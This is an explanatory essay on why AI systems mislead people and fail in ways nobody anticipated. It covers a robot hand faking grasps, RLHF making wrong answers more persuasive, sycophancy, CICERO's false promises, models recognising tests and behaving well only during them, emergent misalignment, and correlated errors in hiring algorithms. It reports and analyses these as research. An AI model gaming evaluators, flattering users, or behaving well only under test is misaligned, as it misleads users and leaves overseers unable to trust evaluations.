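**P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)**

A clip two points ahead should therefore win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the predictor's points until these probabilities fit people's choices. The points measure what people like when they watch a clip. This matches success only if they can see whether the robot succeeded.

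OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced a method for training AI systems on human preferences, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

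### Why the hand needed no idea of a person

The training method did not require the hand to represent the evaluators in order to mislead them. Early in training, its movements varied more or less at random. Some would have put the hand in line with the object, and an evaluator would prefer those clips to ones where it waved about elsewhere. The predictor then scored such movements higher, and training made them more common. Closing fingers around an object takes more coordination than hovering in front of it, so training probably produced the fake grasp first. Harmless flies came to look like wasps in much the same way, because birds left the most wasp-like ones alone.

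The reward predictor models a human in one sense, since it predicts which clip a person will choose, but it doesn't represent what the person believes. It supplies rewards during training, and the finished hand runs without it.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. Its overseer approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones (all these figures are invented). The overseer therefore approves 270 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the approved answers are wrong. If training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, and the overseer approves 40% of them, it approves 280 wrong answers. Over half of the approved answers are now wrong, although the system is right as often as before. The overall approval rate has risen from 34% to 55%, which a developer could easily mistake for progress.

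*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls the share of accepted answers that are wrong "false trust". Greater skill at the task reduces it. If the system got 700 answers right and the overseer still approved 40% of the wrong ones, false trust would be only 16%. More capability therefore helps when it makes more answers right, but is harmful if it only makes wrong answers look better.

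### Language models that became more convincing

Developers adapted the 2017 method to language models, where it is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

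| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings made for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. After training, the first model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent, whereas the untrained version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The second model's faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

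This experiment now looks weaker than it did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward program for the question task never received the passage, so it couldn't reward correct answers. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. When they repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model, restored the missing text and made some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human judging or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

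The critique gives good reason to doubt the size of the effect in the question task, but Chandna and colleagues accept the mechanism and say it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. The two experiments are consistent with the idea that training for approval reinforces whatever methods the model has for winning it. A model that can read the passage gains more by being right than by arguing better, but a model that can't read it can only gain by arguing better. If so, the danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the system to do or for the overseer to check.

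### Flattery that comes from imitation

A model can learn to tell people what they want to hear even without training for approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at each stage of training in three small open models. After training on example conversations, but before any training on preferences, the models already reached at least 92% of their score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

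Even before being given the example conversations, the models gave up correct answers under pressure from the user in 59 to 78% of cases. They had presumably learned some of this by imitating text written by people, who often agree with each other out of politeness. Some of the example conversations may have come from models that had themselves been through approval training, in which case that training would still be part of the cause. Imitation, like the hand's training, doesn't require an intention to mislead.

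Sycophancy can harm users without any intent on the model's part. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two versions of a chatbot on questions that contained a misconception. The more sycophantic version was more validating in 90% of trials but more accurate in only 23%, while the other version was more accurate in 68%. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people had to discover a hidden rule. Their confidence rose by 9.5 points when feedback confirmed their guesses and fell by 20.6 points when it contradicted them. Sycophantic feedback also made people less likely to find the rule. An ordinary GPT chatbot raised confidence by 5.4 points, statistically equivalent to the effect of feedback chosen to confirm the guesses.

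### What deliberate deception takes

A person who lies on purpose wants something, has some idea of what the listener believes, and expects the lie to change it. An AI system would need equivalents of all three:

1. a goal that a false belief would serve;
2. a model of what the overseer believes;
3. a forecast of how a false signal would change that belief.

The system has no use for deception without the goal, and it needs both the model and the forecast to choose which false signal to send, though it might still send one that works by luck.

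*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception more broadly, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, because it's controversial whether AI systems have them and because the paper is concerned with the risk that the behaviour creates. By this definition the hand deceived its evaluators. The definition is reasonable for counting harms but less helpful for choosing a remedy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists deception under "Agency", beside goal-directedness, which is the right category for deliberate deception but not for what the hand did.

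Changing what the overseer can see could, in principle, distinguish intentional from unintentional misleading. Suppose the researchers had moved the camera a metre to the left after training. A hand that had merely learned to hover would have gone to its usual place, and the evaluators would have seen the gap between it and the object. A hand that was deceiving them on purpose, and knew about the move, would have shifted into the new line of sight. The distinction is still a matter of degree. If the researchers had kept moving the camera during training and given the hand's program the camera's position, training alone might have produced a hand that followed the camera, and such a hand would already have a crude model of the overseer.

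### A program that knew one game

CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is a good test of whether deliberate deception requires broad knowledge of the world, because Meta (2022) described it as "only capable of playing Diplomacy". In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO played 40 online games against people and scored more than double their average.

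CICERO had all three ingredients within a board game. It chose moves that improved its expected result. It predicted each rival's moves from the board and their conversation, and took into account that the target of a planned attack wouldn't know about it. Before sending a message, it estimated how the message would affect the other players' moves, and discarded messages that would leave it worse off.

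Meta's researchers tried to keep CICERO from using these abilities to lie. CICERO based its messages on the moves it planned for that turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues call it "largely honest and helpful". Park and colleagues dispute this and call it an expert liar. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the false promise, because CICERO planned the attack before it made the promise.

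"Expert liar" seems too strong for CICERO's play overall. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between CICERO and people and used software to look for broken promises. It found them in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to humans and 1.5% of the messages humans sent each other. The software was rather unreliable, since only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real, and it couldn't detect a false offer of alliance. CICERO was also less persuasive, talking humans into a move in 10.9% of its attempts, about half the human rate of 21.1%. But it won 20 of the 24 games, so it evidently didn't need to be an exceptional liar to win.

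CICERO's design also allows a more innocent explanation of the North Sea promise. It recalculated its plans whenever it sent or received a message, and it considered only how its messages would affect the current turn's moves. It could therefore have told England one thing and Germany another without a plan that connected the two. The transcript alone isn't enough to determine whether it had such a plan. The case is better evidence that a narrow program can have the ingredients of deliberate deception than that CICERO combined them on purpose.

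CICERO's language model had learned from internet text, so it had some knowledge of the world outside the game. But Park and colleagues also describe game-playing programs that misled opponents without using language. Pluribus bluffed human poker players into folding, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, sent troops to places it wasn't going to attack. A deceiver needs knowledge of its target and of what the target can see, and in a game a narrow program can have all of that knowledge.

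Outside games, an overseer's beliefs depend on much more, such as how a laboratory runs its tests and which records its staff read. A general model can learn a good deal about this from its training text. So although deception doesn't require generality, a general system is much more likely to know enough to deceive its overseers.

### Models that can tell when they are being tested

By 2026 the most capable models had these ingredients to some extent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and they tried to predict how the scorer would treat their answers. They showed little sign of reasoning about deceiving people, but a system that can work out what a scorer will accept can probably also work out what a person will accept.

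A related ability is test awareness, which means telling a test apart from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common among models. *Dangerous Capabilities*, a textbook chapter, explains the concern that a model could use this ability to score well on safety tests and then act harmfully once people rely on it. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 2% of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its testers would measure a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true one. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise without correcting the error.

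A model can believe it's being tested without deceiving anyone, and that belief doesn't always make it behave better. If the belief is wrong, the model may take risks it would otherwise avoid, as Claude perhaps did when it attacked real companies.

A system can also behave differently in tests without being aware of anything. *Dangerous Capabilities* recounts a simulation of evolution in which researchers tested self-copying programs in isolation to remove those that multiplied too fast. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and went on multiplying outside it. None had to understand what a test was, because those that happened to stop at the right moment survived.

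A model that passes its tests and then misbehaves in use has not necessarily recognised the tests. Written reasoning that mentions being tested is better evidence that it did. But the absence of such a mention proves little, since models' written explanations often leave out what determined their answers, as Park and colleagues point out.

### Better judging, or fewer ingredients

Removing agency from the finished hand would not have prevented the deception, because a recording of its movements, played back with no goal and no ability to adjust, would have fooled the evaluators just as well. The hand also had hardly any generality to remove. Making it worse at grasping would only have made training more likely to produce a fake grasp.

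It helps when overseers can judge better, as the white lines allowed them to. In the example with 1,000 answers, an overseer who went back to approving only 10% of the wrong answers would cut false trust from over half to about a fifth. Overseers can judge better with more time, better tools, or known correct answers where these exist. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models misled people far less often. False trust also depends on how a system presents its answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that it was lowest when users saw reasons both for and against an answer, and very high when they saw only reasons in favour. If a model picked up the habit of misleading people through imitation, developers also have to change the examples it learns from, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

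Better judging also helps against deliberate deception, but only while the system can't predict what the judge will miss. Removing one of the ingredients of deception is more reliable. Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" removes the goal, since a system without one has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone. As in the spam example, though, a person or scaffolding can supply a goal. Developers can also limit the information a system has about its overseer, for instance by keeping descriptions of safety tests out of its training data. But an assistant needs to model what people believe to explain anything to them, and CICERO could hardly have negotiated without doing so.

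The remedies can conflict. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment to reduce sycophancy by telling a model how suggestible its evaluator is. During training, each one-digit addition problem comes with a label showing how strongly the evaluator rewards agreement with the user. When the model is later used, the label describes an evaluator who can't be swayed. This might well reduce sycophancy, but it also teaches the model to adjust its answers to the person judging them, a skill that a deliberate deceiver also needs. That seems harmless for one-digit sums but riskier for a general model that pursues goals.

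Developers also can't assume that a detector for one kind of misleading behaviour will catch the other. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where 50% is guessing, at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary training for approval. Because the researchers planned the first model's flaws, this isn't a direct test of whether the tool can detect a model's own deliberate deception. Even so, developers still have to check whether a model's answers are right when a lie detector finds nothing.

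## General-purpose chatbots: why their failures cannot be listed in advance

Developers have to decide what to test before they can check how a system behaves. This is manageable for an insulin pump, which does one job for one kind of patient. But people ask a general-purpose chatbot about tax, heartbreak, Python and fishing, so nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong.

### Safety inside a stated boundary

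Safety engineers usually start with the limits within which a product will be used. The maker of a medical device states its intended use, meaning what it does, for whom and in what setting. A self-driving car has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Engineers then list the hazards within those limits, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. For an infusion pump, these include a blocked tube, a dead battery and a nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0. The engineers estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, add a safeguard such as an alarm, and test it.

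A list of a self-driving car's possible failures may still have gaps. Uber's software in Tempe made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, though this was easy to foresee. Gipiškis and colleagues consider overlooking a risk the key challenge in identifying risks, and warn that their own catalogue for general-purpose AI isn't exhaustive. But defined operating conditions make gaps easier to find, because engineers can go through the road types, weather and road users one at a time.

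*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that general models have so many applications, each with its own risks, that evaluating their safety becomes "intractable". Khlaaf compares them with aircraft. Regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every purpose. Inspecting a machine-learning model's design doesn't reveal the remaining risks either, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns.

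### Abilities that nobody looked for

A year earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a model's average performance quite well from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, but can't predict its specific abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. An ability can also go unnoticed after training until someone happens to type an input that reveals it.

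To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which people arrested in a Florida county would reoffend, a job they think no language model should do. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring program. When the prompt included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. A team checking a chatbot for bias in job references would have had no reason to test its predictions of reoffending.

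### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the updated chatbot as praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

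OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately could not reveal a fault caused by combining them, and none of the tests used to decide on the launch tracked flattery.

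OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Its published rules for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed it. Some expert testers felt the new model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the other tests looked good and trial users liked it. The failure looks more like the result of a bad process than of an impossible task, and OpenAI has since added a test for sycophancy.

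A general chatbot has far more known hazards than anyone can test thoroughly, so developers have to choose which to focus on, and the right choice depends on how people use the product. OpenAI says people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. ChatGPT's main uses changed because its users found new ones, whereas an insulin pump's intended use stays the same until the maker changes it.

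### A fault in code that spread to everything else

Flattery was a known hazard, but nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code.

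*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and 6% of the time to 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

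At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates for three kinds of harmful advice. Two other papers used data with no harmful content. *Position* (2026) describes training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained models on wrong answers to ordinary questions.

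| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Risky financial advice | 34.5% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Dangerous sports advice | 27.3% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Unusual aesthetic preferences | 5.9% | *Position* |
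| Mildly wrong maths answers | 4% | Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |
| Very wrong maths answers | over 60% | Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |

The models and questions differ between sources, so only rates from the same source are comparable.

Harmful results from harmless-looking data are the hardest to anticipate in a list of hazards. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models to assert a single false fact about a recent event, which resembles how a developer might update a model with news. The models became most misaligned when they had learned to state the false fact but their internal activity still favoured the true one. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets, although the filter and a second screening model caught 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A team that had listed harmful training data as a hazard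 and screened for it would therefore have let nearly all of the false facts through.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Researchers disagree about why the fault spreads. Wang and colleagues attribute it to personas, patterns of character that a model picks up from its original training text. They found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's internal activity; strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Nadaf blocked a similar set of internal patterns throughout training, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. But the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, and Nadaf tested only one fairly small model.

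In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Closer questions tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answer was. Models trained on the same content as code instead of advice gave roughly half as many misaligned answers on average. A complete change of character should not depend so much on distance or format. Still, unlike a correlational study, Nadaf's experiment intervened on the suspected cause, so personas probably explain part of the effect.

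Whether developers can forecast the spread matters more for safety testing. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject partly predicts the rate in other subjects, even for a model they had left out when fitting the relationship. Developers can therefore add emergent misalignment to their lists and estimate its size, but only because somebody had already discovered it by accident. The forecast also doesn't help a developer who doesn't know that the training data is faulty.

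### What 10,000 clean tests can show

If a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests reveal no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a developer who sees no failures in *n* such tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

If a chatbot passes 10,000 tests without a failure, it could still fail as often as 3 times in 10,000 uses. If people use it a billion times a day, that would be 300,000 failures a day. Lowering this limit to one failure a day would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

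*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast rare failures from a small test. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour. It then measures how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries, and uses that trend to forecast the worst cases in a larger set. The forecasts work for sets up to 1,000 times the size of the test. A test of 10,000 queries can therefore cover 10 million uses, which is 1% of a day's use if a chatbot is used a billion times a day.

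Both methods also require someone to specify the failure. OpenAI could have run a million tests on the GPT-4o update without measuring its flattery if none of the tests scored flattery.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. When they don't, they can badly underestimate how often a model fails. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model behaved well towards a user who was bored on a road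 trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to one who was bored on a fishing trip.

A model might fail only on prompts in one unusual format. If it failed on 22% of those prompts, and one real prompt in 1,000 used the format (both figures are invented), it would fail 220,000 times in a billion uses. Tests that never used the format would find none of these failures, however many the developer ran. But 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use would include about ten in that format and would probably reveal a couple of failures. A sample of real prompts is therefore much more useful than a larger set of questions the developer made up, though a new product has no real prompts to sample.

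This problem also affects repairs. Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when the prompts contained cues from the code. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from testing with the wrong questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise a different doubt in *An Emergent Mirage*, where the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they made the good and bad training answers similar in length.

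### Taking generality away

For the removal test, harm is the number of harmful answers a day of kinds that the developer never tested for.

A program that can only look up bus times can fail in only a few ways, such as giving the wrong time, the wrong stop or a cancelled service, and its maker can test for them all. It cannot endorse a delusion, and a fault in its training could not spread to medical advice. Restricting a chatbot to one such task would remove most untested kinds of failure, so the harm they cause depends heavily on generality. In practice, some of that harm would remain because people would take their other questions to a different chatbot.

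A narrow system's hazards are easier to list, but they can still be serious. An insulin pump does little besides deliver insulin, yet an overdose can kill. The drug-design model's main hazard was also serious, though it was obvious once somebody asked about it.

A general model stays general even when its permitted uses are restricted. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them the full range of GPT-3. An airline that builds a booking assistant on a general model may have the same problem. Engineers can keep a self-driving car on its permitted streets by tracking its location, but a chatbot's filter has to recognise a forbidden subject in any wording a customer might try.

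A less capable model would have fewer hidden abilities for testers to miss, but it would make more ordinary mistakes. Removing agency would have made little difference to either failure, because GPT-4o and the models with emergent misalignment did their damage through text replies to prompts. An agent with the same fault could act on its own bad advice, which would make the harm worse. The number of people affected also depends on deployment breadth, because a fault in a model that serves millions reaches all of them at once.

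### Limiting failures without listing them

Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This can work well for a hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge notes, because the hospital controls the input and a doctor can check the summaries. Separate assessments can't cover a public chatbot. Khlaaf's framework has 17 areas of application, from conservation to law, and people use chatbots in all of them.

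Another approach is to limit the worst the system could do by restricting its tools and access, as Replit did after its agent wiped a live database. A chatbot with no tools can't send money, even if training left it with an unknown fault. This firmly limits the system's own actions but not what people do after reading its answers, so it would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery.

Capability thresholds work in a similar way for a few extreme harms. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if a model might have it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. Several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. This caution is sensible when a test is incomplete. If a model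 lacks the ability, no unforeseen fault can make it provide that help. But a test may miss an ability the model has, and thresholds don't cover harms that nobody has named. The safety tests that could block the GPT-4o update mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, so the update passed them easily despite its flattery.

Monitoring a model in use can catch failures that nobody predicted, as it did with GPT-4o. It limits how long a failure lasts, but can't prevent the first cases. About five days passed between the start of that release and its complete withdrawal. At a billion uses a day, a fault that affected 3 in 10,000 uses would cause 1.5 million failures in five days. GPT-4o's flattery was also easy to notice because many users saw it and complained. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt looks like its training data, monitoring might miss it for months.

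Developers can also build narrow models from general ones, usually by fine-tuning, but this often leaves the general abilities in place. Fine-tuning is also the process that produced emergent misalignment. Mukherjee and colleagues limited the spread of unsafe behaviour by adjusting only the last few layers of a model. This did not work for sycophancy, which spread to other subjects about equally whichever layers they trained.

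It is safer to use the general model only to produce training data for a narrower program. Suppose a firm has the model sort 100,000 customer emails among eight departments, then uses the results to train a small program that can output only a department's name. The firm still can't list every email the program will misread, and the program may copy the general model's mistakes. But each department's emails can go to only seven wrong departments, which makes 56 possible kinds of error, and the firm can work out the worst consequence of each. The program can't answer the emails, though, which may be what the firm wanted a chatbot for.

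## Many employers, one hiring model: failures that happen together

A person wrongly rejected by one employer's software can usually apply elsewhere, but this helps much less if the next employer uses the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Other researchers also use the term for similar algorithms. Hiring has moved partway toward a monoculture. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, and that by May 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

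### Ten employers in numbers

Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. Many applicants get a rejection or two, but practically nobody gets no interviews. If the employers all use one model, which gives an applicant the same score every time, the chance of being rejected by all ten is 1 in 10, so about 100 of the 1,000 applicants get no interviews.

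Both cases produce 1,000 wrong rejections, an average of one per applicant. Every employer's software accepts 90% of good applicants in either case, so the two cases would look the same even if all ten employers published their accuracy figures. To see the difference, somebody would have to follow the same applicants from one employer to the next.

Real cases fall in between. Suppose 2% of good applicants have something that every program marks down, such as a long career break, and the programs' other mistakes are independent, with each employer still rejecting 10% of good applicants in total. All ten employers then reject the same 2% of good applicants, which is 200 million times the share they would all reject if their mistakes were independent. Yet the correlation between any two employers' mistakes is only about 0.18, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so a modest overlap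 between pairs can hide a group of people whom every employer rejects.

### Why firms might share a model that hurts them

Firms have a reason to use the same algorithm if it is more accurate than their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can leave the firms themselves worse off. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm uses either its own private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared one, and hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of extra accuracy at which each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it.

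Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. Suppose also that a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, as in one of the cases Kleinberg and Raghavan consider. A firm's average hire is then worth the following.

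| | Other firm uses its private ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its private ranking | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| This firm uses the shared ranking | $127,700 | $123,600 |

The shared ranking pays a firm more in both columns, so both firms choose it and get $123,600 each, though they would have got $124,100 each if both had used their own rankings. The loss comes from whichever firm hires second, because a shared list leaves it with the list's second choice, while its own list might pick out someone the first firm overlooked.

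The loss in this example is only $500 per hire, and both firms gain from sharing if the shared ranking improves from 60% to 62%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. The result matters mainly because it shows that firms' own interests won't reliably keep them from using the same model.

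### What happened to real applicants

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the same people getting bad results from every decision-maker. They measured it by dividing the observed rate at which people fail with every decision-maker by the rate that independent errors would produce. In the ten-employer example, this ratio would be a billion. Training models on the same data reliably raised the ratio on three datasets.

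*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same pattern in commercial products. It compared three companies' systems on each of eleven datasets for recognising speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On recordings of spoken digits, the error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%, so all three should have failed on about 2.7% of recordings by chance, but they failed together on 12.9%.

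Improvements to individual systems helped surprisingly little. On average, only 10% of the mistakes a system corrected were on cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected. One of Amazon's systems corrected 303 mistakes in a year, none of them on such cases.

The closest real data to the ten-employer example come from pymetrics, a vendor that scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the results of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, each with the software's average rejection rate of 42%, that figure would have been only about 0.02%. One likely reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's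 game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against them in every application they made during that time.

Some of the 4% may have suited none of the jobs, so the figure isn't the share of good applicants who were shut out. Also, people who keep applying do so partly because they keep being unsuccessful. To deal with this second problem, the researchers had 495 of the vendor's models score 939 applicants, including for jobs they hadn't applied for. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when applicants were limited to a random selection of jobs like those they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

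In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms, and the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess in the pymetrics data, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers designed their applications to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates that the firms would all have rejected.

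### The objection that somebody still gets the job

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Ten employers with ten vacancies each will hire 100 people whether they use one model or ten. Using one model changes who gets hired, and successful candidates may benefit because they get more offers to choose from.

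This is a strong reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it is weaker where the number of places isn't fixed. A bank can lend to everyone it considers a good risk, and a fraud filter can freeze any number of accounts. It also matters whether the same people lose out every year. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that a varied set of employers could also keep rejecting the same person. Both points are fair, but a model that misreads a career break will probably misread it again next year.

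They are more concerned that a shared system learns too little about the options it doesn't choose. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were collectively better at identifying the best option than one group with shared information.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Ten employers could buy from ten vendors and still share mistakes if the vendors' models had learned much the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great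 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

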